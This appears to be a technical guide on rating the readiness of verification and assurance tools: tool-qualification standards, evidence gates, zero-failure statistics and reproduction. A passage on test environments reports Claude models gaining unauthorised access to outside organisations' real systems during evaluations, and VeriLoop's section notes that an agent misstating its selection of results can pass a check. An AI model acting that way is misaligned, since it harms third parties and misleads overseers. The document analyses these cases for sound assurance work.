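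The lowest level among a system's parts is only an upper limit on the system's level. If parts that have each reached level 9 elsewhere have never run together, their combination has not met the usual condition for level 4. GAO lists interfaces and integration among the significant causes of system failure, so raters should treat each important connection as a part that needs its own evidence.

Whether a part is essential can also depend on the design. In the Anthropic and Theorem pipeline, a faulty proof from Claude would not cause a missed violation, because the checker would reject it. Hardly anyone therefore needs to read the proofs, which run to roughly 600,000 lines each. The theorem statement, the model of the processor and operating system, and the checker with the platform it runs on must all be correct. Claude is still essential for producing a proof, so a claim about how often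 the pipeline succeeds would have to include Claude's readiness level.

### Mature components in new systems

A readiness level applies only to a particular use, so a new tool is not mature just because it is built on a mature component, though developers often argue otherwise. The new system may change the component's inputs, surroundings and purpose. For example, a solver with years of successful use in chip design could perform poorly on a neural network because the problems are far larger and involve different arithmetic. The solver would remain at level 9 for chip design, but its starting level in the new verifier would be whatever the tests on neural networks support.

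GAO found this mistake in the US Army's Crusader artillery programme. In 2002 it reported that the Army had overestimated how mature the critical technologies were. The Defense Department said one reason they had not all been identified was the Army's long experience with some of them. GAO recommends reassessing any inherited technology when its form, fit, function or operating environment changes. Old records are still useful if the assessment team also records the technology's earlier purpose and every design change since.

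### Checking the test environment

A claim's scope also includes a description of the test environment, which can be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

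Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. It found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator, and the fourth incident was among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

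A readiness rating needs separate evidence that the test environment is isolated. Before each run, someone who didn't configure the environment can confirm that outside connections fail, and during the run the team can record any network traffic that leaves. If the check fails, the results come from a different environment than the one in the scope, and the rater can't use them as planned. The check also protects other people, because everyone involved will take fewer precautions in a test they believe is sealed.

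Raters should distinguish these cases from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported the same summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the environment matched its description. The problem was the model's unauthorised behaviour, which a configuration check would not have caught.

### How the cost of an error sets the evidence

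The decision in the last row of a scope statement determines how much evidence is enough. Suppose the verifier examines 2,000 scenes before each release, of which 100 are unsafe. With the error rates from the invented test in the first section, it would wrongly pass about 10 of the unsafe scenes and raise about 84 false alarms. If each false alarm takes an hour to investigate, all of them would take one engineer about two weeks.

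The harm from the 10 missed violations depends on how the company uses the verdict. If every detector then goes through track tests that catch eight of the violations, two remain. If the company sells the car based on the verdict, all 10 remain, and somebody may die. The program and its technical record are the same in both cases, but a company could reasonably accept the evidence for the first use and reject it for the second.

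Safety standards turn this reasoning into a procedure, called tool qualification, for deciding whether people may rely on a tool's output for a stated use. According to LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety*, all the standards have a classification phase, which establishes how much confidence in the tool is needed, and a qualification phase, which provides that confidence. LDRA sells testing tools, so it has a commercial interest, but the standards do follow this pattern.

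| Standard | Question about the tool's errors | Question about catching them | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-330, used with DO-178C (aviation) | Can the tool insert an error into the aircraft's software, or only fail to detect one? | Will the team drop other checks because of the tool's output? | TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5 |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Could a malfunction introduce an error or fail to detect one? | How likely is it that someone would prevent or notice the wrong output? | TCL1 (no qualification) to TCL3 (strictest) |
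| IEC 61508 (general industry) | Can the output end up in the running program, or can the tool only fail to reveal a defect? | No separate class; the team assesses its reliance on the tool and how the tool might fail | T1 (neither) to T3 (can affect the program) |

The aviation and automotive scales run in opposite directions, so a certificate is easy to misread. Tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the most demanding level in aviation, while tool confidence level (TCL) 1 means that a car maker need not qualify the tool at all.

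### DO-330 in aviation

Fantechi and Gnesi (2011) explain in *On the Adoption of Model Checking in Safety-Related Software Industry* that the older aviation standard DO-178B separated development tools, which can introduce errors, from verification tools, which can only fail to detect them. A compiler is a development tool, while a model checker, which searches a system's possible states for violations, is a verification tool.

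DO-178C, the current standard for airborne software, divides verification tools into two groups. Criterion 3 covers a tool that might miss an error in the activity it automates. Criterion 2 covers such a tool when the team also uses its results to justify reducing some other activity. A criterion 2 tool needs tool qualification level 4 (TQL-4) for the two most critical classes of software and TQL-5 otherwise, while a criterion 3 tool always needs TQL-5. A tool that can insert errors falls under criterion 1 and needs a level between TQL-1 and TQL-4, depending on how critical the aircraft software is.

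The slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools* use the example of a model checker that examines the logic for switching an aircraft's flight guidance between modes. One requirement is that exactly one mode is active. If the model checker only replaces a manual review of that logic, it meets criterion 3. If the team also cuts some of its testing because the model checker found nothing wrong, it meets criterion 2, and for the most critical software the required level rises to TQL-4.

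The team can avoid qualifying a tool by checking the tool's output manually. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for aircraft software, says that a tool needs qualifying if it automates a DO-178C verification process and nobody plans to review its output manually. Other industries can use DO-330 too, but AdaCore, another tool supplier, notes that each must define its own criteria for choosing a tool qualification level.

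Few formal tools have been through the process. NASA therefore commissioned a simulated qualification of a model checker called Kind 2 between 2014 and 2016, according to its *DO 330 case studies RC*. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues describe two routes in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. In the first, they prepared a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the second, Kind 2 produced a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate qualified checker could verify. The second route is attractive because a checker is usually much smaller than the tool whose work it checks. Both were exercises, so they show that qualification is feasible but not that an authority has approved Kind 2 for a particular aircraft.

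### A classification under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 combines the two questions in the table. A tool has impact TI1 if no malfunction could introduce or hide an error in something that matters for safety, and TI2 otherwise. The team then rates its confidence that someone would prevent or detect a wrong output as high (TD1), medium (TD2) or low (TD3). A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets TCL1. A TI2 tool gets TCL2 if rated TD2 and TCL3 if rated TD3.

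Suppose that the car company uses its verifier to decide whether a detector is ready for release, and that the braking function has safety integrity level C, the second strictest of four.

The verifier can't alter the detector, but it can miss a violation, so its impact is TI2. Nobody rechecks a scene that the verifier has judged safe, so an error is unlikely to be caught and the detection class is TD3. Together, these classes make the verifier TCL3. At integrity level C, the standard highly recommends either validating such a tool or developing it under a safety standard. Validation means testing the tool against requirements for this purpose, analysing its known malfunctions and examining how it behaves under abnormal conditions.

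If the company adds track tests in varied light and can show that they would catch a fair share of the verifier's mistakes, the class becomes TD2 and the tool TCL2. Confidence from earlier use, or an evaluation of how the developers built the tool, then becomes a highly recommended method. If a separately built and trusted checker confirmed every safe verdict, the company could argue for TD1 and skip qualification.

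The weak point is the judgement about how likely later tests are to detect a wrong verdict. A few afternoons of track testing will not cover every scene the verifier passed, so a company in a hurry could wrongly convince itself that TD2 applies. A reviewer should ask for examples of wrong verdicts that the later tests caught.

Under IEC 61508, the same verifier is a T2 tool because it can miss a defect but can't create one in the program. The team must document what the tool does and assess how it might fail. LDRA notes that many standards derived from IEC 61508 require a similar level of qualification but don't specify exactly how to achieve it. Those standards leave more to the assessor than ISO 26262 does.

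### Why a level 9 tool may still be unqualified

A TRL of 9 means that a tool has worked in real operation somewhere, whereas qualification concerns one use, in one project, with a particular version and settings. A popular verifier may have helped thousands of engineers find bugs and still have no documented requirements, no list of known malfunctions and no tests of the property a car company cares about. Wide use is also only weak evidence about how often a tool misses violations, because most missed violations go unnoticed.

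ISO 26262 gives some credit for a tool's past use. A company cannot claim this credit by citing download figures, because it has to show that the tool's earlier purpose and conditions of use were comparable, that the version is the same, and that someone recorded the tool's malfunctions systematically.

Conversely, a level 6 prototype may need no qualification if people check everything it produces. Adding a rule such as "qualified tools only" to the TRL scale would be a mistake because it would mix a tool's maturity with its qualification. A rater can report both separately, for example by rating a tool level 9 for use in software companies and unqualified for release decisions on braking systems.

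### AI-based tools

None of the three standards has a separate class for AI-based tools. DO-330 dates from 2011, the second edition of IEC 61508 from 2010 and the second edition of ISO 26262 from 2018, so they were not written with proof-writing language models in mind. Their classifications still apply because they depend on what a wrong output could do, not on how the tool works. An AI system that writes proofs for a trusted checker should get a fairly lenient classification, because the checker can reject invalid proofs. An AI system that reads code and declares it safe, with nobody checking, would be TCL3 under ISO 26262.

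Newer documents cover only part of the gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, distinguishes AI inside a safety system from AI used only to develop one, but as a technical report it sets no requirements. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, addresses confidence in the software used to build AI models, which is different from trusting an AI model as a verifier.

IEC 61508 treats software that can directly influence a safety system at run time as part of that system. A learned monitor that can stop a running machine is therefore outside these tool classes and has to meet the requirements for safety software.

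After classifying an AI tool, a team faces the harder problem of qualifying it. To validate a tool, a team must be able to state what it should do, foresee how it might fail and test the version they will later use. A hosted language model may give different answers to the same question, and its provider may replace it without notice. A team that wants to rely on the model's verdicts without checking them should at least have a fixed version under its own control, and repeat the validation whenever it changes versions.

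## Writing the evidence gates between levels

Evidence gates are the written conditions a tool must meet, with evidence on file, before it gets the next level. A team needs them to turn a claim scope into a level. Published scales leave much of the detail to whoever writes the gates.

### What makes a gate checkable

A gate is checkable if two reviewers who disagree about the tool would still reach the same decision from the same file. Each gate therefore needs a stated claim, a threshold fixed before the test, a named artefact (the record that holds the evidence), a named judge and a rule for failure. The table applies these requirements to the pedestrian verifier from the earlier sections.

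| Part | Too vague | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The verifier works on realistic scenes | Version 3.2 misses fewer than 1% of the unsafe scenes in the company's road footage |
| Threshold | Good accuracy | No missed violation in 299 unsafe scenes, and at most 10% undecided |
| Artefact | Test results | The complete run log, with a digital fingerprint of the program, the detector and every scene |
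| Judge | The team | The head of vehicle testing, who did not work on the verifier |
| Failure rule | Fix it and test again | One missed violation fails the gate; a new attempt needs a new version number and new scenes |

Teams can weaken a claim without noticing. To prevent this, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) freezes the list of claims before any checking tool runs and translates each test back into plain words. A translation such as "this code checks only the case a = 2, b = 3" makes it obvious that the test covers less than the claim.

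A team has to set the threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise, if the verifier misses two scenes out of 299, the team can decide afterwards that two misses were always acceptable. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) points out that an acceptance rule chosen after seeing the responses needs its own error calculation. The gate also limits undecided verdicts, because otherwise a verifier that always answered "undecided" would pass.

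The artefact must contain counts as well as percentages. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported 0% with no denominator does not establish that there were exactly zero failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about AI models, in which only one result gave both the exact number of harmful outputs and the exact number of trials. The log should also distinguish a test that found nothing from a test that never ran. Eigner and colleagues' software stops the whole run if it can't reach one of its tools.

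The judge at each gate needs the authority to refuse. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) had language models work on one problem in economic theory under three arrangements. In the arrangement with a reviewer gate, the reviewer rejected an entire sub-goal. A single model working alone produced the most polished output, which had also received the least checking. We can't draw a general rule from one problem and one operator, but judges should probably read the log before the write-up.

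Software can automate part of the assessment. *Relic and Gumi* (2026) describes a script that blocks broad claims about a conversational agent if any of seven kinds of evidence is missing or below its threshold. Such a script reliably catches a missing file, but it can't assess whether the study in the file was sound. The developers call their script "self-authored" and do not present it as independent validation.

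### A ladder for assurance tools

The ladder below is a synthesis that no standard prescribes. It starts from NASA's software levels and adds conditions on reproduction and wrong verdicts, which NASA's table lacks.

| Level | Evidence on file |
|---|---|
| 1 | A written account of the principle, with an outside review |
| 2 | A description of the property, the verdicts and the intended user; first code running on made-up cases |
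| 3 | Correct verdicts from the core method on small cases with known answers, some of them unsafe |
| 4 | The whole tool runs, and another team member gets the same result on a clean machine |
| 5 | Outside reproduction, success on an external corpus, and agreement on every claimed platform |
| 6 | The tool handles full-scale problems inside a user's workflow |
| 7 | Users pilot the tool on live work |
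| 8 | The finished version is qualified for a stated use |
| 9 | A record of sustained operation, with monitoring for wrong verdicts |

Levels 1 to 3 stay close to NASA's. The small cases at level 3 must include unsafe ones, because testing only on safe cases can't show whether the tool misses violations. At level 1, a team could reasonably accept a review by colleagues instead of a publication, because many useful tools begin unpublished.

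NASA first expects the key components to work together at level 4, so that is the earliest level at which someone can repeat a run of the whole tool. Using a clean machine may matter more than having a second person do the run, because a verifier on its author's computer can depend on a solver that the author installed and forgot to list. 577 Industries' *Reproducibility* page describes a strict version of this gate. A reviewer starts from a fresh copy of the code, works offline with fixed tool versions, and runs the demonstration twice to confirm that the outputs are identical. Lavin and colleagues ask for reproducible analyses earlier, at MLTRL level 2. That is a sensible alternative where prototypes tend to become products, though it takes effort on code that many teams will throw away.

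Level 5 is the first level that requires evidence from the relevant environment, which for an assurance tool consists largely of other people's cases and computers. A good result from the developers might depend on their unwritten know-how, on cases they tuned the tool to, or on one particular machine. Each of the three conditions for level 5 rules out one of these explanations, and a tool that meets only two stays at level 4. Lattice Substrate (2026), a software project whose library must give identical output everywhere, describes passing tests as "a confidence signal from one machine" and requires repeat runs across operating systems and processor types before each release. A rater could defend moving outside reproduction to level 6 for a commercial tool that outsiders can't easily obtain, but a level 5 rating would then rest on the developers' own runs.

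At level 6, NASA expects full-scale, realistic problems and partial integration with existing systems. Problem size should have its own gate because a verifier's running time can grow much faster than the network it analyses. The user's workflow adds file formats, memory limits and deadlines that may not apply in a laboratory run. Since level 6 calls for only partial integration, a rater could test the software on full-scale problems at that level and in the user's workflow at level 7.

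Level 7 requires live work because live cases include ones nobody thought to select. Whether the verdicts must also affect real decisions is an open question. A pilot in shadow mode, where they don't, is safer, but a stricter rater could count it as level 6 and require real decisions for level 7, much as the lander's navigation system reached level 7 when it began to guide a vehicle.

NASA places completed verification and validation at level 8. Because this ladder rates a tool for one stated use, that work must include any tool qualification required for that use. A rater who wants outsiders to be able to compare the levels with plain TRLs should report qualification separately.

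For level 9, NASA requires successful operation with engineering support in place. That is too weak for an assurance tool, because a verifier that misses violations can still run for a year without any apparent problem. Monitoring should therefore include rechecking a random sample of "safe" verdicts by another method. A rater could define the required operating record by length of time or number of decisions, but the number of decisions is better for a tool that people use only a few times a year.

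### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a tool fails each case independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 299, that chance is just under 5%, so a tool with a failure rate of 1% or more would be unlikely to pass all 299 cases.

The 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n clean trials is the value of p that makes a clean run 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Medical researchers use the same formula to bound the rate of side effects in small trials, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains.

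| Independent trials, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 95% is how often the method avoids setting the bound too low. It is not the probability that this tool's rate is below the bound, which also depends on what was known about the tool beforehand.

For missed violations, only unsafe cases count as trials. The invented test in the first section had 100 scenes but only 10 unsafe ones, so even with no misses it would have supported a claim that the missed-violation rate was below 26%, not below 3%. If one road scene in twenty is unsafe, a team needs about 6,000 random scenes to get 299 unsafe ones.

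The threshold should be based on how the software will be used. If each release involves 100 unsafe scenes, a miss rate of 1% means about one missed violation per release. To keep the chance of any miss in a release below 5%, the company needs a miss rate of about 0.05%. Demonstrating that rate takes roughly 5,800 trials on unsafe scenes without a miss.

A test designed in advance to tolerate one failure needs 473 trials to support a failure rate below 1%. A team that planned for 299 trials, saw one failure and then ran another 174 has run a different test, because it would have stopped and passed the tool if the first 299 had been clean. Since the tool can pass at either point, one that fails 1% of the time has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

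Repeated attempts cause a bigger problem. A verifier that misses exactly 1% of unsafe scenes has about an even chance of at least one clean run in fourteen attempts, even with new scenes each time. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. If a company allows five attempts and gives each a 1% chance of wrongly passing, each attempt needs 459 clean trials.

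The meaning of a clean test record can also depend on what happens after a failure in deployment. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an AI agent that must pass four steps to complete a dangerous task, and evaluators who test each step ten times without seeing a success. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in deployment before the record no longer supports 97.5% confidence that the risk of completion is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test.

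### Correlated and adaptive tests

The formula assumes that trials fail independently. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) analyses 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent, in which the agent never broke a rule limiting it to one call per message. Treating the runs as independent gives a bound of 0.66%. But the runs came from 114 tasks, with four attempts at each, and an agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again. Counting tasks instead of runs raises the bound to 2.6%.

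Benchmarks built from templates have the same weakness. Kaur calculates that if each template produces 25 prompts whose outcomes have a correlation of only 0.1, the set carries roughly 29% of the information that the same number of independent prompts would. For the pedestrian verifier, 299 frames from a single drive on a wet evening might amount to little more than one trial.

Adaptive testing makes trials easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred probes to a model, choosing each one after reading the previous answer, has run one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed population. A second trial would mean starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes.

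A single adaptive trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a system, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 benchmark prompts with no harmful responses, when the benchmark has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But testers can know the 90% figure only if they have tried their method on a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report doing this.

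Developers can also adapt to a test set by using it repeatedly, since they learn a little about the cases from each result. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated this problem and proposed letting analysts query the reserved data only through an algorithm that limits what they learn. *TAME* (2026) cites a system that scored 5 to 20 percentage points higher on its reused data than on separate test data.

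*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) acknowledges that reused benchmarks often show less distortion than worst-case theory predicts. But in the experiments in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), simple attacks produced models that ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. A gate should therefore use fresh cases for each attempt. If fresh cases are too expensive, the judge can limit the number of attempts and tell the developers only whether they passed, but then the simple formula no longer applies and the bound has to be looser.

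Even a large independent sample is not evidence about deployment if it comes from the wrong population. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts were at least three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries were ordinary ones, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. The gate's judge should ask how the testers selected the cases, and the artefact should include the answer.

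### What a proof gives instead

A proof can cover every case, so there is no need to sample cases or estimate a failure rate, but it depends on assumptions. Huang separates exact claims, which hold for every run under stated assumptions, from results on a named test suite and from statistical bounds on risk.

The customer service agent's rules forbade restoring a phone line after the records showed that the contract had ended, but it did so in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied. A small program that refuses such requests makes this violation impossible, provided that every request passes through the program and the agent's history keeps the contract record. The guarantee depends on the recorded contract, so if the record is out of date, the agent can still restore a line whose contract has ended. The guarantee also applies only to the agent with the program installed, so it can't raise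 the rating of the agent without the program.

For a mathematical proof, the main assumption is that the formal statement means what people think it means. Eigner and colleagues give the example of a claim that the maximum of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so their tools refuted the claim when 0.37 was treated as exact and proved it when 0.37 was treated as rounded. A reader who saw only "proof accepted" would not know which version had been proved.

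A gate for a proof should name the statement, the axioms, the checker and the person who compared the statement with the claim. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, the placeholder "sorry" lets an unfinished proof compile, so Eigner and colleagues accept a Lean result only if it contains no "sorry" and uses only the three standard axioms. They also suggest changing one hypothesis or constant and running the check again. If the check still passes when the change should matter, the proof did not use that hypothesis or constant.

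Most assurance tools need evidence from both proofs and tests. A proof might show that the pedestrian verifier's analysis never misses a violation in the network it receives, while tests estimate how often the converter passes it the wrong network.

### VeriLoop's checks on research claims

*VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a working set of gates for research by AI agents. Each claim enters a register as "proposed" and becomes "supported" only after it passes seven automatic checks.

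| Check | The claim fails if | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Logs | A log is missing, empty, cut short or altered | Files on disk |
| 2. Repeats | The experiment ran with fewer random seeds than planned | The agent's declaration |
| 3. Selection | Test data, or data of unknown origin, guided the choice of result | The agent's declaration |
| 4. Baselines | A declared comparison method has no evidence attached | Entries in the register |
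| 5. Ablations | The record shows too few runs with one component removed | Declared counts and a log file |
| 6. Wording | Someone revised the claim after the latest evidence | Sequence numbers in the register |
| 7. Uncertainty | The logs of a study with three or more planned seeds give no error range or similar figure | A text search of the files |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone copying the design. An agent that misstates how it selected its results can pass the third check. The sixth check can't establish that the claim existed before the experiment unless someone also stored the claim outside the system. People may override a failed check, but they must record a name and a written reason. This is a good rule for any gate because it lets a reviewer count the exceptions.

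The blind test of VeriLoop covered two other parts of the system, a number tracer that searches the logs for every reported decimal number and a code scanner that looks for suspicious patterns, such as invented data that replaces a missing file. Yang and colleagues locked both and ran them on 21 unseen research tasks, of which the agent completed 18. The code scanner raised no false alarms. The number tracer raised two false alarms among 289 numbers, both harmless. One number was a midpoint that the code had calculated but not logged, and the other came straight from the input data.

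These results on false alarms are encouraging, but by the zero-failure formula, 18 reports without a false alarm support only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below about 15% per report. The results provide no evidence about missed violations, because all 18 reports turned out to be sound. VeriLoop would therefore not yet meet the external corpus condition for level 5.

The only figures on missed defects come from 16 earlier cases, which the developers had seen when they finalised the checks. The automatic checks blocked five of the seven defective cases, though one was blocked for a reason unrelated to its defect. They also blocked two of the nine sound cases. The two defects they missed were a formula that divided by the wrong sample size and a conclusion that went beyond the data. The developers had reclassified one case from defective to sound after an audit. They published the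 results under both labels, which is the right way to handle a rule that changes after the test.

All three AI reviewers that examined the same cases caught the five planted defects, but one reviewer missed one of the two naturally occurring defects. A team that tests its verifier on planted violations may therefore get a bound that is too optimistic for real ones.

### Five criteria for admitting a tool

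Eigner and colleagues address the separate decision of whether a tool may take part in checking AI-produced research at all. They were responding partly to OpenAI's release of 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, far more than human referees could read in a reasonable time.

The evidence gates require a tool to have documented semantics, so that people can state exactly what a verdict means. The tool needs a validation record suited to its type, such as a small trusted core or a tested library of algorithms. It must be versioned so that someone can repeat a run. An AI agent must be able to read its complete output, including warnings and failures. The tool also needs a known basis for trust, such as formal proof, exact arithmetic or numerical computation with stated tolerances.

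The pedestrian verifier could meet all five criteria and still be too slow for a real detector, so they do not correspond to any one level. They also specify no error rates, and "suited to its type" leaves much to the judge's discretion. They work best as entry conditions, perhaps at level 4, because a tool that fails one of them will be hard to test properly later. For example, a hosted language model without fixed versions fails the third criterion, however accurate it is.

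The criteria have also not been tested to see whether they separate good tools from bad ones. Eigner and colleagues ran their mathematical tools on two short claims and did not do the later audit of whether the checks matched the claims. They recommend combining tools that are trusted for different reasons, but acknowledge assuming that such tools fail on different cases.

### Changes that reopen a gate

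Each readiness level applies to a single version. When a change produces a new version, the old one keeps its level and the new one starts at the level supported by the evidence that still applies. The starting levels below come from the same synthesis as the ladder.

| Change | Evidence to renew | Level until then |
|---|---|---|
| New model inside an AI-based tool | Everything from level 5 up, on fresh cases | 4 |
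| New compiler, solver or other dependency that could alter a verdict | Clean-machine run, then error tests and agreement on every platform | 3, then 4 |
| Additional platform | Agreement on that platform | Unchanged on the old platforms |
| Much larger inputs of the same kind | Full-scale runs in the user's workflow | 5 |
| Different users or a different decision | Pilot and qualification | 6 |
| Missed violation in real use | Cause, repair, and a new error test on fresh cases | 4 for the repaired version |

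A compiler update can usually reuse the old test cases, because nobody made the update in response to them. If the rebuilt verifier again misses none of the 299 unsafe scenes, the 1% bound holds for the new build. But once developers have repaired the tool to handle particular scenes, success on those scenes shows only that the repair worked there. Yang and colleagues follow this rule for VeriLoop. They updated the number tracer after the blind test, partly to deal with its false alarms, and say the new version needs a fresh test before they can claim an improvement.

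Unannounced changes are the hardest to handle. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that earlier logs stop being representative after an undeclared change to a tool, the software that runs a model, or the model behind a fixed name. A team can record version identifiers with every verdict, rerun a small fixed set of cases each week, and investigate any verdict that changes. However, a set of 50 cases will often miss a change that affects one verdict in a hundred.

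A proof about machine code normally stops applying when the compiler changes, because the new compiler produces a different program that the old theorem does not cover. If the team replaces the AI model that writes the proofs but keeps the same trusted checker, it needs to renew only its claims about how often the tool finds a proof and how long it takes.

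## Independent reproduction

An assurance tool needs outside reproduction to reach level 5 on the ladder in the previous section. "Reproduction" can mean anything from rerunning a script to testing the same claim by an unrelated method, and each can catch different errors. The file should therefore record who did the reproduction and what they received from the developers.

### Degrees of reproduction

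The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes computing research, has separate terms for three degrees of reproduction. Its *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as researchers reliably repeating their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the authors' own artefacts, such as code and data. Replicability means that an independent group gets the same result with artefacts it developed completely independently. The table adds a fourth degree, for which ACM has no separate term.

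| What happens | ACM's term | Errors it can expose | Errors that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers repeat their own run | Repeatability | Random variation, lucky results | Anything peculiar to their computers or habits |
| Another team reruns the same code and data | Reproducibility | Missing dependencies, unwritten steps, misreported numbers | Bugs in the code, mislabelled data |
| Another team writes its own version | Replicability | Bugs in the code, gaps in the written description | Mistakes that both teams make, a flawed method |
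| Another team tests the claim by a different method | None | A method that does not measure what it should | Assumptions that both methods share |

Suppose the developers of the pedestrian verifier report no missed violations in 299 unsafe scenes, but their scoring script counts a program crash as a correct verdict. A second team that reruns the script will get the same perfect score. A team that writes its own script will probably notice the crashes. Neither team will notice if the simulated scenes make low sun look too dim, but a team that films real streets at sunset might.

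ACM swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020, so its badges are easy to misread. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that badges issued up to 14 May 2020 follow version 1.0, in which "replicated" meant a rerun with the authors' artefacts. A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 is therefore weaker evidence than one from 2021.

### ACM badges

ACM badges for research papers fall into three groups. "Artifacts Available" means the authors have put their material in a public archive. "Artifacts Evaluated" means reviewers found the material documented, complete and possible to run. Material that others can easily reuse gets a higher grade. "Results Validated" covers two badges, one for results that another team has reproduced and one for results that another team has replicated.

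Under sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a guide for computer systems conferences, reviewers for the "Results Reproduced" badge try to obtain the main results on the authors' setup or a comparable one, within an allowed tolerance. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* conceded that rerunning author-supplied artefacts is "a weak form of reproducibility", though an important first step.

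Reviewers usually want the artefact to pass. The 2021 artefact committee of POPL, a conference on programming languages, aimed for a 100% acceptance rate. Guidelines from cTuning (2018) let reviewers discuss problems with the authors throughout the evaluation so the authors can fix them. This is a good way to improve research software, but nobody tries hard to prove the result wrong.

A "Results Reproduced" badge could satisfy the level 5 condition for outside reproduction if it covers the same version and claim. The "Artifacts Available" and "Artifacts Evaluated" badges could not, because the reviewers may never have obtained the reported results.

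### Confirming an assessment and testing its robustness

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a related distinction in its report on outside assessments of AI models. In confirmatory assessments, outsiders examine the developer's own evaluation. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or check whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In robustness assessments, they examine the same safety claim with their own methods, which can include trying to get around a model's safeguards.

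According to the Forum, rerunning tests often uncovers coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. A review of methods can show that a test of dangerous biological capability really measures textbook knowledge, but it can't reveal a bug that appears only when the test runs. Robustness assessments can reveal risks that the developer never tested for, though their quality varies and few people have the necessary skills.

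For the pedestrian verifier, a confirmatory assessment could rerun the 299 scenes. A robustness assessment could search for new unsafe scenes that the verifier passes. If the search finds one, the developers' report may still be accurate, because it covered only their scenes. "Independently assessed" could describe either, so a rater should ask which one took place.

The Forum also describes supplementation, in which outsiders add expertise to the developer's own assessment. That can improve the assessment, but it isn't an independent check on it.

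### The August 2026 study of vulnerability validation

A successful rerun can establish little, as *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) illustrates. The study covers AI systems that are supposed to demonstrate that reported software vulnerabilities are real. Chen registered a protocol in advance, including the behaviour that would count as confirmation for each flaw, and then ran the published artefacts.

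Chen's search covered January 2023 to early August 2026. It returned 815 records, and 104 papers met the criteria. Of these, 59 (57%) had a publicly reachable artefact, and Chen sampled 18 of those artefacts to run. Ten completed their stated workflow as supplied, and one more did so after a repair to its software environment. The other seven failed, mostly because the list of required software was missing or unusable, or because the workflow relied on outside services or data.

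Chen then ran all 102 cases in one benchmark. Each case pairs a known flaw with a script that reports whether it has reproduced that flaw. In 58 cases, the identifier in the script was for a different flaw than the one on the label, and at least some of those scripts actually tested the wrong flaw.

Chen graded the evidence by asking four questions about each case. The table covers 87 runs from the main phase, and its last row adds four cases from a 20-case pilot.

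| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Does the run produce a signal, such as a success message? | Yes in 34 of 87 runs |
| G2 | Does the signal match the behaviour expected of this flaw? | Yes in 23 of the 34 |
| G3a | Does the signal disappear when the input is harmless? | Yes in 9 of 19 cases, no in 7, no usable answer in 3 |
| G3b | Does the signal disappear when the program is a repaired version? | Yes in 10 of 30 cases |

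A case that passes G2, G3a and G3b receives the verdict E1, strict confirmation. E2 means the case passed G2 and G3a but was not tested on a repaired version, and E3 means the evidence is incomplete. Only two cases had reached E1, but that number is a minimum because Chen had not yet run every check on every case.

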